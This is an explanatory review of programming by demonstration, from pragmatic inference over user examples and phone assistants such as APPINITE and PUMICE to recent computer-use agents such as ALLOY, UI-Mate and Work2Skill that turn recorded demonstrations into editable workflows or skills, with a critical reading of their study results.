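The 1/3 comes from imagining a learner that takes examples literally. That learner would give "all invoices" a probability of 1 after seeing a spreadsheet moved and 1/2 after seeing a PDF moved. A helpful user who means "all invoices" and chooses in proportion to these values will move a spreadsheet two times out of three and a PDF one time out of three. The probability of "only PDFs" is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4. It is above 1/2 because a user who meant "all invoices" would more likely have moved a spreadsheet.

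Linguists use similar reasoning, which they call pragmatics, to explain how listeners understand more than a speaker's literal words. This reasoning depends on the teacher choosing informative examples, which the felicity conditions don't require. A user who moves a PDF has shown all the work and made no irrelevant moves, but may still have chosen an uninformative example.

Pu and colleagues work through a slightly larger example. A user is thinking of an unbroken segment in a row of four cells, and reveals that it covers the two middle cells. Four segments fit: the middle two cells, the first three, the last three, and all four. A literal learner gives each a probability of 25%. A learner that expects a helpful user gives 31% to the middle two cells, 28% to the first three, 21% to the last three and 19% to all four. The segment that most people would expect ranks first, but only by a small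 margin.

### A robot that expects a helpful teacher

To test the idea on people, Pu and colleagues built a system that guesses patterns on a seven-by-seven grid. Each square holds a colored chicken, a colored pig or a plain pebble, and the system can represent 17,976 patterns. Users see a target pattern and place symbols one at a time on an empty grid. After each symbol, a "robot" displays its best guess at the whole pattern.

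Forty-eight people recruited online each taught ten patterns to two robots. The white robot took the symbols literally and treated every pattern that fitted them as equally likely. The blue robot assumed that the user had chosen the symbols to be informative. Neither was trained on data about people. On average, users needed 2.8 fewer symbols with the blue robot (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22), and 77% of them found it easier to work with.

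They explained the difference in their comments. They had to place pebbles around the pattern to show the white robot where it stopped, but they could mark opposite corners for the blue robot and let it infer the size. If the pattern had been larger, a helpful user would have put the symbols farther apart.

This is good evidence that people who are trying to teach choose informative examples, and that a system can benefit from expecting them to. It is weaker evidence of how much a real system would gain, because the white robot did not rank its candidates, whereas SMARTedit and FlashFill do. Pu and colleagues also wrote a simple ranking by hand that favored patterns with fewer chickens and pigs. With a simulated helpful teacher, the pragmatic robot needed 3.34 symbols on average, and a robot using the hand-written ranking needed 3.8. Most of the benefit may be available from an ordinary ranking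 that suits the task, though somebody has to design it, and they did not test the hand-written ranking with people.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation. To judge one example, the system has to consider which other examples the user could have given for each candidate, and how a literal learner would have responded to each of those. Pu and colleagues could do this exactly for 17,976 patterns but not for the huge sets of programs in systems like FlashFill. Later papers look for substitutes that need less computation. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) uses neural networks, and *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) uses rankings.

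### When the user is only working

Pu and colleagues had asked people to place a few symbols strategically, but users of programming by demonstration often care more about finishing their work than about programming the system. Lau and colleagues designed SMARTedit for these users, who tend to start with whatever comes first.

This can mislead a system that assumes the user chooses examples to teach it. Suppose the user with the invoices wants to move all of them and is working down a list that starts with the PDFs. The user moves three PDFs, and the system multiplies the odds of "only PDFs" by three for each one. This brings the odds from even to 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. The correct probability is still 1/2, because the user would have moved the same three files under either procedure. If the system takes over at this point, it will not move the spreadsheets.

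A system that takes examples literally avoids this error, but it may have to wait a long time for a useful example. The SMARTedit task that needed 19 demonstrations was to convert an array of 117 numbers to another format. The right procedure and a wrong one with a higher weight gave the same results until the nineteenth number, which crossed the end of a row. Lau and colleagues calculated that three demonstrations would have been enough if this number had come up early. Someone working through the array in order would not reach it sooner, but a teacher who knew about the row break could have shown it first.

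They were therefore looking for ways for the system to find unusual cases itself, as FlashFill does when it highlights a cell. Questions from the system also make the user's motive less important. If the system picks an invoice saved as a spreadsheet and asks whether to move that too, its choice of file is not evidence of what the user wants, but a truthful answer settles which of the two procedures is right, whether or not the user was trying to teach the system.

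## SUGILITE and ALLOY: demonstrations explained in ordinary language

Asking users questions works only if the system asks about the right thing. The alternative is to let users explain their choices, as they did with Turvy, where a hidden researcher interpreted what they said. From 2017, Toby Li, Brad Myers and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built phone assistants that could interpret such explanations themselves, within limits. Current language models can interpret far more, but these assistants show clearly what a sentence adds to a demonstration.

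### Finding the parameter in the request

Li, Azaria and Myers described SUGILITE, the first of these assistants, in 2017. It records and repeats actions in ordinary Android apps. When SUGILITE cannot carry out a spoken command, the user demonstrates how to do it.

Suppose the user asks for a cup of cappuccino and then demonstrates how to order one in the Starbucks app. SUGILITE finds "cappuccino" both in the request and among the user's menu choices, so it makes the drink a parameter. It also collects the other drinks on the menu as possible values, which lets the user ask for a latte later without another demonstration. Halbert's handsaw program lacked this kind of comparison between the request and the user's actions.

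This works only if the request contains the relevant word. If the user asks for a restaurant reservation and taps "Charlie Palmer Steak" in a list, nothing in the request explains the choice. SUGILITE could ask about it in a dialog box, but only after the tap, when the app might already have replaced the list with another screen.

### Why the user chose this item

*APPINITE* (Li, Labutov and colleagues, 2018) extended SUGILITE to handle such choices. When several descriptions fit the item a user taps, it holds back the tap to keep the list on the screen, and asks the user to explain the choice in a sentence.

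To interpret the answer, APPINITE represents the screen as a graph of objects and the relations between them, such as which object is above or beside another. It also finds prices, distances and times in the text and converts them to common units so that it can compare them. A parser then translates the user's sentence into a query over the graph. For "the cheapest coffee", the query would be roughly:

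```
(ARG_MIN containsPrice (join hasText "coffee"))
```

This query finds the items labeled "coffee" and returns the one with the lowest price. APPINITE uses the query as the data description and applies it to whatever list is on the screen in later runs.

The sentence and the tap can each rule out readings that the other allows. Suppose a shopping app lists three packs of coffee:

| Position | Brand | Size | Price | Price per ounce |
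|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alba | 10 oz | $8 | 80¢ |
| 2 | Brio | 24 oz | $12 | 50¢ |
| 3 | Corso | 12 oz | $9 | 75¢ |

The user taps Brio and explains, "I'm choosing the cheapest coffee."

| Reading | Fits the tap on Brio? | Fits "the cheapest coffee"? |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy Brio | Yes | No |
| Buy the second pack in the list | Yes | No |
| Buy the largest pack | Yes | No |
| Buy the pack with the lowest price | No, this is Alba | Yes |
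| Buy the pack with the lowest price per ounce | Yes | Yes |

The sentence rules out the first three readings, and the tap rules out the lowest price, the most obvious meaning of the sentence. APPINITE might not find the remaining reading by itself. If it took "cheapest" to mean the lowest price, its query would return Alba. It would then show the user that the description did not match the tap, and the user could reword the description.

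The mismatch is useful, but it appears only when the two readings pick different items. If Brio were on sale for $7, it would have both the lowest price and the lowest price per ounce. APPINITE would find no mismatch, and the user might not discover the difference until the readings picked different items in a later list. APPINITE asks for more detail when a description matches several items, but this check doesn't catch a description that matches only the right item for the wrong reason.

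Before building APPINITE, Li and colleagues asked 45 online workers to demonstrate tasks and explain their actions. They discarded 32% of the responses as irrelevant or careless. Of the remaining descriptions, 88% of those from people without detailed instructions would have helped a system generalize, as would all of those from people who had seen examples of good explanations. These results are encouraging, but they exclude careless responses, which a working assistant would have to handle.

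Six people then tried APPINITE on 20 choices each, in eight apps. It produced the intended query on the first try in 106 of the 120 cases, and in the other 14 after the participants reworded their descriptions. However, the experimenter had pointed to the feature that each description should use. The test therefore shows that people could put a known reason into words the parser could process, but not how often they would give the right reason for a choice of their own.

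### What counts as hot

APPINITE could find the closest restaurant but not "restaurants within walking distance", because it had no definition of walking distance. *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (Li, Radensky and colleagues, 2019) describes its successor, PUMICE, which asks users to define unfamiliar terms.

In the main PUMICE example, a user says, "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino." PUMICE recognizes a condition and an action but cannot interpret either. It first asks how to tell whether it's hot, and the user answers that the temperature must be above 85 degrees Fahrenheit. PUMICE then asks how to find the temperature. The user opens a weather app and points to the current reading, which PUMICE has highlighted along with any other temperatures on the screen. The user demonstrates the coffee order in the same way.

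Finally, PUMICE asks what to do if it isn't hot. The user asks for a hot latte and doesn't have to demonstrate again, because the drink is already a parameter. The question covers the case missing from a single recording, which people often omit from their descriptions too. In a preliminary study with 58 online participants, 18% of the descriptions lacked an alternative where one was needed, and another 33% left it for the listener to infer.

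In the same study, people described tasks more precisely when they saw a screenshot with an arrow pointing to the relevant information. Only 9% of them used vague or unclear terms, compared with 33% of those who didn't see an app. For example, people who saw a screenshot tended to give conditions such as "before 7 pm" instead of "daytime". Li and colleagues had assigned people to the two groups at random, so the screenshots probably caused the difference.

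A definition from one task may not fit another. If the user later tells PUMICE to start a timer when the oven is hot, PUMICE asks whether "hot" means the same as it did for coffee. The user can keep the comparison, change the threshold to 400 degrees, and demonstrate where to find the oven's temperature. Without this question, PUMICE might start the timer because of warm weather.

Ten people used PUMICE for four tasks, and all of them succeeded, taking 19 to 25 minutes in total. The study did not compare PUMICE with another system, and a tutorial had encouraged participants to define their terms with information they could find in apps. One participant doubted that teaching was worth the time for a task he could do "with 5 taps".

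### ALLOY: a recording becomes an editable graph

ALLOY applies the same combination to agents that use language models to operate a web browser. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which Toby Li co-wrote, gives the example of someone comparing phones. The user searches for the iPhone 17 Pro, reads the specifications and price on Apple's website, and then looks for reviews on Reddit.

A browser extension records the user's clicks, typing and page changes, along with the labels of the page elements involved. It filters out clicks on blank areas and waits until the user finishes typing to record the whole entry rather than each keystroke.

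ALLOY then uses language models in three roles. One extracts the user's goal and any constraints from the recording. Another turns the raw events into a list of actions, such as searching for a product. The third combines their results into a few larger tasks and writes instructions for each, including its purpose, the information it needs and what to do if something is missing from the page.

The sample output that ALLOY gives the second model includes the action "select cheapest flight". If a recording contains only a click on a flight, the model has to guess that the user chose it for its price, since it might also be the earliest or the first in the list. APPINITE would have prompted the user for the reason, while ALLOY writes its guess into the workflow, where the user can correct it.

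The tasks appear beside the web page as boxes connected by arrows. Users can add, delete or reconnect boxes, demonstrate a task again, or rewrite its instructions. When the user runs the workflow, a separate agent carries out each task, and tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time. Agents that only follow a recording don't show the user how they have interpreted it in this way.

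To reuse the workflow, the user types that they want to research the Huawei Mate 60 Pro instead of the iPhone. One model replaces the details of the original run, including product names and websites, with labeled placeholders, and another fills them in for the new task.

The typed instruction mentions only the phones, so the model has to infer that Apple's website should become Huawei's while Reddit should stay the same. General knowledge makes this easy, but it would help less if the user had bought the iPhone from a particular shop, because the shop might be a firm preference or just the first one the user found.

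This last model is also prompted to replace the detailed steps with a general description of each task. This makes the workflow easier to use on a website with a different layout, but it may also remove some of the user's own way of doing the task, which was a reason for demonstrating it.

### Twelve people try ALLOY

Li and colleagues tested ALLOY on 12 people aged 20 to 24, nearly all of whom had used web agents before. Each person did three tasks: one with ALLOY, one by prompting a single agent, and one by building a graph by hand, so four people tried each combination of task and method. The table shows how many were satisfied with the result of their first attempt.

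| Task | ALLOY | Prompting one agent | Building the graph by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting about a trip on social media | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Planning a weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Collecting news about US visa rules | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The paper concludes that demonstrations became more useful as tasks became more complex, but the first attempts do not support this. ALLOY's whole advantage over prompting comes from the easiest task, and prompting did slightly better on the other two. With four people in each cell, however, the differences could easily be due to chance.

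ALLOY's advantage is clearer in the participants' ratings. On the two harder tasks, participants gave it an average of 6.1 out of 7 for overall experience, compared with 4.0 for prompting, and found it less mentally demanding. They also rated building a graph by hand as easier than prompting, so some of the benefit may come from dividing a task into visible parts, with or without a demonstration.

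Users corrected several kinds of mistake. Before running a workflow, one user set two tasks to run at the same time instead of one after the other. A recording can't show which the user wants, because a person working alone has to do one task first. Another user found the wrong departure information in the results and rewrote the instructions for that task. When a workflow failed badly, users reconnected its parts and added new tasks with written instructions.

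Only two of the 12 noticed that the graph kept changing while they demonstrated. The others could still inspect it afterwards, but showing an interpretation early doesn't ensure that users catch mistakes early.

All 12 participants adapted their ALLOY workflow to a similar task within two attempts. The new tasks mostly required changing a value in the same procedure, such as replacing Chicago with New York. ALLOY could not yet represent conditions or loops, so the study did not test the generalizations that had caused earlier systems the most trouble.

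### Demonstrating once and asking for the rest

ALLOY required its users to give demonstrations. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, studied what people do when they can choose between direct edits and typed requests. Eighteen people, most of them data journalists, made interactive maps with a tool that accepted both.

The participants made only 181 of 2,946 edits, or about 6%, through language. They usually knew how to make a change by hand and saw no reason to describe it. But five worked out the style of one map layer by hand and then asked the language model to apply that style to another. Ziegler and colleagues compare this to programming by demonstration. The first layer served as the example, and the request specified where to repeat it and what to change.

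One participant had styled a map of the 2024 election in swing states and wanted the 2020 map to match. In the request, the participant warned the model that the two datasets used different scales for the Democratic lead. The model copied most of the style but missed three settings, including the opacity and the direction of the color scheme. The participant noticed that the maps still differed and fixed the settings by hand.

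Other mistakes were harder to see. Another participant asked for a map colored by the Democratic lead, and the model used the total number of votes instead. The map looked plausible, so the participant didn't notice. Checking for such errors takes time, and several participants said even a few would cancel out the benefit of automating the work.

All 18 participants completed an assigned map with the combined tool, and all 18 also did so with a version that had no language model. Only nine succeeded by prompting GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. That result is already dated, because in July 2026 a newer coding agent completed two of the three assigned maps from the written task alone. The preference for direct editing may be weaker among people with less experience of graphical mapping tools.

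### When a correction should apply again

Someone who asks for the same style on another layer has already chosen where to repeat the example. With *ValiAssist*, the system for reviewing feedback on students' programs, the demonstration leaves that choice open. If an instructor adds an invitation to office hours to one struggling student's feedback, the edit shows what to change but not which other students should receive the invitation.

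ValiAssist proposes several rules, runs each on the original feedback, and selects the one whose result is closest to the instructor's own revision. This is a good test of what a rule changes but a poor test of when it should apply, because "when the code has severe issues", "when the code does not run" and "always" could all fit this student and produce the same invitation.

The instructor therefore has to see what the rule does on other students' work. ValiAssist shows which of the rule's conditions matched there and highlights the passages responsible. Instructors can mark passages as positive or negative examples of a term. For example, if a rule about "code examples" misses code in the middle of a sentence, the instructor can select some of that code to show that it counts.

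In the study, 16 instructors ran their rules 49 times with ValiAssist and 26 times with the version that used ordinary prose. With ValiAssist, they also edited the rules more often between runs, and the feedback they approved met 91% of their own criteria, compared with 57% for the prose version. Seeing the rules at work seems to have helped instructors work out what they wanted, as well as check whether the system had understood them.

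### Whether the ambiguity moves into the words

Language can remove much of the ambiguity. In 2013, Manshadi, Gildea and Allen found that a system for simple text editing identified the right program much more often, and much faster, when it had a description as well as examples. A description rules out coincidences, such as an item's position in a list, that might otherwise take many examples to eliminate.

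But words can have several meanings too. In PUMICE, a user might define a good restaurant as one with a rating "better than 2". "Better" means higher if the rating is a number of stars, but lower if it is a place in a ranking, so PUMICE asks which one the user means. A participant in its study described a commute as "worse than 30 minutes", and the parser at first took this to mean less than 30. A current language model would probably get the commute right, but it would still need to know what kind of rating the restaurant had. The user could show that higher is better by tapping a good restaurant with a rating of 4.

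A clearly stated rule doesn't settle every case either. In a separate test of *ValiAssist*, two annotators revised feedback, described the intention behind each revision, and judged whether it applied to 240 other cases. When the language model GPT-4o was given their descriptions, its reported precision of 61% and recall of 99% imply that it applied them to about 210 cases, although they fit only about 130. Rules that ValiAssist inferred from the revisions were applied to about 124 cases, but missed nearly a third of the cases they should have covered. Overall accuracy was similar, at 65% for the descriptions and 68% for the inferred rules.

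GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might apply the same descriptions more carefully. However, some of the difficulty is that the instructor may not have decided exactly what terms such as "severe issues" cover. A better model can't infer a decision the instructor hasn't made, but it can find borderline cases and ask the instructor about them, which brings examples back into the process.

So some of the ambiguity moves into the words, where it is usually easier to discuss. A user can answer a question about what "cheapest" means more easily than one about every feature that two packs of coffee share. The best starting point also depends on the user. Five of the 16 instructors preferred to describe their criteria in words. In an earlier study, people with more experience of giving feedback were less likely to start with a demonstration because they could often state the rule directly.

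## Computer-use agents that follow a recorded demonstration

ALLOY's agents work inside a web browser, but a computer-use agent can operate almost any software. It is a language-model system that reads the screen and issues mouse and keyboard actions as a person would, so unlike Eager and Familiar, it doesn't need applications to report events in detail. It can also attempt most tasks from a typed request, so a demonstration only has to supply what the request leaves out. In an example from *Work2Skill* (2026), the request "submit my reimbursement" leaves open which internal website to use, which receipts to attach and what to check before submitting.

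As in ALLOY, a model turns the recorded actions into written steps, which it may group into subtasks. The model is usually also given screenshots from before and after each action, and it often adds a guess at the action's purpose. Most of these systems give the agent the written steps as guidance, along with the current screen and the new request, rather than retraining it on the recording.

Suppose a user records one expense claim. At least two readings fit each of these actions:

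| What the user did | Readings that fit | What general knowledge suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Typed 42.50 | Always 42.50, or the amount on the receipt | The amount on the receipt |
| Attached "taxi.pdf" | Always this file, or the receipt for the new claim | The receipt for the new claim |
| Chose the project "Harbor" | Always Harbor, or the project the expense belongs to | Probably the second, unless the user has only one project |
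| Unticked "Notify my manager" | Always, or only for small amounts | Little either way |
| Used Firefox | Firefox is necessary, or it happened to be open | Little either way |

The model makes many of these choices when it writes the description. "Enter 42.50" and "enter the amount on the receipt" describe the same keystrokes. If the model writes the first, the agent may correct the mistake during the next run, when it reads a receipt for a different amount. But if the model writes "untick 'Notify my manager'", nothing on the next claim form will indicate that the user meant this only for small amounts. The user can catch the mistake before that run only if the system displays the description.

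### Following every step

A system can limit wrong generalizations by generalizing very little. *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that strictly follows a single demonstration. GPT-4o turns each recorded action into an instruction with an expected result, such as clicking the Windows Start icon to open the Start menu. The agent carries out the instructions in order, finding each target on the current screen. A verifier compares screenshots from before and after each action. If the step has failed, a backtracker tries to restore the earlier screen, for example by closing a pop-up window, and the agent tries again.

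This strictness is needed because errors compound across steps. If the steps succeed independently with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the whole task succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ. A fifty-step task has a 36% chance of success if each step succeeds 98% of the time, and a 78% chance if each succeeds 99.5% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested Instruction Agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks with automatic checks. Three leading open-source agents had all failed 130 of these tasks. The researchers picked 20 of those at random and had people record demonstrations. The agent completed 12 of the 20. It completed nine without the backtracker, and eight without the backtracker or the verifier.

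The agent repeated the same tasks people had demonstrated, so it had almost nothing to generalize. The test shows that an agent can follow a route it might not have found by itself. The failures Li and colleagues list are also errors in execution, such as clicking in the wrong place or misjudging whether a step had worked.

Following a demonstration strictly protects some choices that an agent would otherwise override. In one of the paper's examples, a user prefers Firefox because it stores their passwords and history, and an Amazon order may go through only there. Agents tend to pick the most common way of doing something, so they could miss this preference. Instruction Agent would follow the demonstration and use Firefox without needing to know why, so it would also use Firefox for a user who had no preference.

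### UI-Mate: milestones instead of a script

*UI-Mate* (2026), an August report from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes an agent that can depart from the recording. A model first annotates each recorded action with the state of the screen, the user's apparent intent, the action itself and the visual cues that identify its target. It then divides the recording into subtasks:

demonstration = (s₁, s₂, ..., s_N), where each s = (goal, completion criterion, steps)

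At every step, the agent receives a checklist of every subtask's goal, but detailed steps for only the current subtask. Once the screen meets that subtask's completion criterion, the agent marks it complete and receives the details of the next. In earlier trials, giving the agent the whole demonstration at once could make it lose track of its progress.

In one example, the agent adds shooting to a simple game in Godot, a program for making games. The demonstration has 323 actions in seven subtasks. One subtask is to write the code that creates a bullet, then link this code to the bullet's file. Its criterion is that the code is present and a settings panel shows the file in the right slot.

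The steps leave out screen coordinates, so the agent has to find each target on the live screen. Tencent's team also trained the model not to copy the workflow, using examples in which it matched the screen, matched only partly, or was irrelevant. The team omitted minor actions such as scrolling, so the model had to work them out from the screenshot.

This training teaches the agent to depart from the recording when the screen doesn't match it, which solves the old problem of icons that have moved. It doesn't help the agent skip an incidental step that still works, because nothing on the screen shows that the step is unnecessary.

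The team ran the same tasks with and without a demonstration:

| Demonstration of | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | 10 long tasks, mostly in Godot (average score) | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| The same task | 30 OSWorld tasks (average score) | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| The same task | 33 office tasks (average progress) | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| The same task | The same 33 office tasks (fully completed) | 17.2% | 35.4% |
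| A related task | Pilot with 10 office tasks | No figures | No figures, but "net positive" |

The largest gain comes from 30 OSWorld tasks that favored demonstrations, because the team chose tasks that UI-Mate had failed and a stronger agent could solve. The demonstrations were also unusually clean. Most came from a stronger agent, and human annotators filled in missing parts and removed detours, so they met felicity conditions that ordinary users often break. Even so, the agent did worse with a demonstration than without one on four of the 30 tasks. The team suspects that it misapplied the procedure or followed it when it conflicted with what was on the screen.

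On the office tasks, the average run grew from 173 to 216 steps. Without a demonstration, the agent often stopped after doing only part of the work, such as the first few of several repetitions.

Only the last row of the table tests generalization to a different task. The team has 45 human recordings, each paired with a task that has a similar structure but different names, values and starting conditions. It has tried ten of these pairs and considers the results too unstable to report in full. The pilot was "net positive" when the demonstrated segment was repeated to match the number of items in the new task. If the user had processed two job applicants and the new task had five, the workflow would contain five copies of the steps for one applicant.

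This adjustment settles much of the generalization in advance, because the agent no longer has to infer from two applicants that it should process all of them, or work out when to stop. Familiar's users supplied similar information by typing in the number of repetitions.

A demonstration can still settle a choice that the request leaves open. In another Godot task, the agent had to set which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, it changed one copy of the character in one level. The user in the recording had opened the character's reusable template, and the agent did the same when given the recording. The two operations look almost identical on screen. If the annotating model had described the step only as "select the player and attach the bullet", the description would have matched the recording but left out whether to change the template or a single copy.

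In Tencent's desktop app, users can read and edit the workflow before choosing to attach it to a task. The app keeps their edits separate from the model's text, so neither overwrites the other. The benchmark results don't show how many misreadings users would notice.

### Flat logs, named groups and stray details

*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* directly tests how much of the benefit comes from dividing a recording into subtasks, which UI-Mate's results don't show. Henry Lieberman, Tinker's author, co-wrote the paper. The experiment used 85 Google Slides tasks, 43 with vague descriptions, such as "make this slide look more professional", and 42 with precise ones. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, tried each task three times in each of five conditions, for 1,275 runs in total. A task counted as passed if at least two of the three runs succeeded.

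| What the agent received with the request | Vague tasks passed, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 33 (76.7%) |
| A flat list of actions | 37 (86.0%) |
| A flat list with a type label on each action | 37 (86.0%) |
| Actions in named groups | 39 (90.7%) |
| Named groups, marked parameters, and conditions before and after each group | 39 (90.7%) |

The agent passed 36 or 37 of the 42 precisely worded tasks in every condition. Demonstrations helped only when the wording of a task left something unspecified.

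The paper recommends named groups over flat lists, but its statistically significant result (p = 0.031) comes from comparing named groups with no demonstration. The agent passed only two more vague tasks with named groups than with flat lists. It had passed both without a demonstration but failed them with the flat list. In one, it had to make a title and subtitle consistent, and it confused the two because the list mixed their steps together. Grouping seems to have prevented some of the harm from flat lists, but two tasks are too few to estimate how often it does.

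Marking the parameters made no difference, probably because each demonstration was made for the task at hand and left little to adapt. The checks on the vague tasks also accepted any reasonable result. For example, a title and subtitle could match at any size, so the test didn't measure whether the agent had learned what the particular user meant by "professional".

The clearest cases of copying an incidental detail were among the precise tasks. The agent passed two of these in all three runs without a demonstration, and failed them in all three with every form of demonstration. The request already contained the right information, but the agent copied coordinates or colors from the recordings that didn't match the task. Leaving out coordinates, as UI-Mate does, would prevent some of these errors. Colors are harder to leave out, because in another recording the color might be what the user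 meant to demonstrate.

### Work2Skill: a recording becomes written instructions

*Work2Skill*, from October 2026, tests reuse more thoroughly. It turns each recording into a "skill", a file of written instructions that an agent can consult during similar tasks. The recorder saves video, mouse and keyboard events, and, where possible, the names and types of the buttons and fields the user clicked.

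A language model then examines the recording, and can view its parts in any order. If a click is unclear, the model can compare the frame where the click happened with a later one. It can also return to the video after drafting part of the skill. It is instructed to replace the example's inputs with general descriptions, and to keep rules for selecting items, calculations, the order of dependent steps and conditions for stopping. If the recording doesn't resolve a doubt, the skill must either include a check that the agent can make on the screen or state the limitation.

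For the expense claim, the model could write that the recording shows only a small claim, so it is unclear whether to notify the manager about larger ones. This would be more honest than choosing one interpretation without saying so. In the experiments, however, the skill went straight to the agent, with no user there to clarify.

The dataset contains 350 demonstrations by people, 286 for OSWorld tasks and 64 for MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal office work and everyday tasks. Four models each wrote skills and then used them. For a second test, the researchers changed the names, values or constraints in the 64 MyPCBench tasks, and the models reused the original skills. A flight booking, for example, might have a new destination, date and seat preference. The table gives average scores out of 100:

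| Model | Same task, no skill | Same task, with skill | Changed task, no skill | Changed task, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 73.5 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38.4 | 44.6 | 42.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 | 34.1 | 27.8 | 36.3 |

Across the four models, the skills added an average of 7.8 points on the original tasks and 7.3 on the changed ones, so they were more than scripts for a single case. On the OSWorld tasks, which the researchers tested only in their original form, the gains ranged from 3.1 to 7.5 points.

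The changed tasks are still easy in one respect, because each came with a new request that specified what was different. If the request includes a seat preference, the agent doesn't have to decide whether the user chose the aisle seat in the recording out of habit or because it was the only one left. The test shows that agents can put new values into a demonstrated procedure, which is what Halbert's parameters were for, but not that they can tell which unstated choices to keep.

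The same recordings were less useful when other methods interpreted them. The researchers adapted two earlier systems, ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial, to produce written guidance. On the changed tasks, guidance from each system lowered the scores of two of the four models compared with no guidance. The drops were all under two points and could be due to chance, but a recording doesn't help by itself.

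One task was to book a table for ten at a restaurant called Cotogna, check three alternatives before confirming, and save two favorites. With guidance from either earlier system, GPT-5.5 made the main booking but didn't finish checking the alternatives and saving the favorites, and scored 55 out of 100. Work2Skill's guidance placed the final confirmation after the other steps, and the agent scored 100. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such omissions occur.

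The quality of the model that interprets the demonstration also matters. When GPT-5.5 used skills written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 75.8 on the original MyPCBench tasks, only about a point more than with no skill. With skills it wrote itself, it scored 85.3.

### Teaching by recording in commercial products

By the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered ways to teach an agent by recording a task. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list workflow recording in its browser extension in December 2025. OpenAI released Record & Replay on June 18, 2026, in the Mac app for Codex, its coding agent, according to the release notes for *ChatGPT Business* (2026). The feature later came to ChatGPT Work, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*. On July 21, Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported that Anthropic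 was adding screen recording with narration to Cowork, part of its desktop app.

OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* describes turning a recorded task into an "inspectable, editable skill". The user starts recording, does the task and stops the recording. Codex then drafts instructions that cover when to use the skill, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. On later runs, the user supplies the values that have changed, such as a report's date range.

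OpenAI's *Record & Replay* leaves some of the generalizing to the user. According to its guide, users should tell Codex their goal and which inputs might vary before they start recording. Afterwards, they should add any "hidden preferences", such as naming conventions, default values and decision points. SmallStar's users also recorded first and edited afterwards. Codex automates far more than SmallStar did, but users still have to notice what is missing from the draft.

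Anthropic relies more on speech. Its *How to create custom skills* recommends talking during the recording, which can last about ten minutes, to explain things the screen can't show, such as why the user skips a step or how they choose between two options. Such an explanation could settle the question about notifying the manager. But the user has to think of giving it, and someone who has always unticked a box may not realize there is anything to explain. APPINITE, by contrast, held back an ambiguous tap and prompted the user for the reason. In a reply to OpenAI's announcement, one user pointed out that spoken commentary often describes only where the person is clicking.

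After the recording, Claude displays a proposed skill on a card, which the user can open to read in full before saving. If the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude may propose changes to that skill instead. Claude then has a second example to work from, but it must also work out whether the user is correcting the old procedure or showing a special case.

The draft is easier to read than a program, but as with Peridot's questions, a user can mistake it for a description of the demonstration. "Untick 'Notify my manager'" describes what the user did, but as an instruction it applies to every future claim. The user would notice this overgeneralization more easily if the instruction were "Don't notify the manager, whatever the amount".

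Neither guide describes a step where the system looks for such ambiguities and asks about them, and neither gives figures for how often users correct the drafts.

### What the model already knows

Peridot's rules covered only menus, scroll bars and similar interface elements. A language model has information about receipts, travel bookings, job applications and most other things people do on computers, so it can make many choices that the early systems could not make, or could make only after several examples. It can work out from a single claim that 42.50 came from the receipt, without a designer adding a rule about receipts. In terms of Bayes' rule, P(h) now comes largely from the model's training instead of from weights that designers set by hand.

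An agent can sometimes get information it lacks about a program from online video tutorials. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches YouTube for tutorials and infers the actions shown from changes on the screen. It then considers every run of two or more consecutive actions and writes a goal for each run that forms a coherent whole. Before each step, the agent picks at most one of these segments as guidance. This raised success rates by 2.1 percentage points on OSWorld and 4.2 on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to three points on OSWorld from a similar use of videos.

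Such videos can show how to fill in a column or export a file, but not which project this user charges taxis to. General knowledge may even make the system's guesses worse for an unusual user, because it favors what most people do. This is the problem with Firefox, and also with Peridot's rules, because Myers ranked them partly by how common each relationship was.

A language model's preferences are also harder to inspect than Peridot's rules, which formed a list that Myers could check and extend. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, and its preferences may vary between runs. *UI-Mate* notes that an agent may fill in the same unstated detail differently each time, so a task that works today can fail tomorrow. Writing the choice into a workflow or skill makes it more stable, even if it is wrong.

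### Whether better models remove the problem

The results of *Work2Skill* are mixed on whether stronger models gain less from demonstrations, as they should if better models made demonstrations unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores without a skill and the smallest gains on both benchmarks, but GPT-5.5 had the second-highest scores and the largest gains on both. These models date from April and May 2026, and newer ones may need less help operating software.

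Better models seem to read recordings better, judging by the difference between GPT-5.5's skills and those of the small Qwen model. They should make fewer mistakes like mixing up the steps for a title and subtitle. In many of the failures in these experiments, the agent likewise had the information but didn't use it properly.

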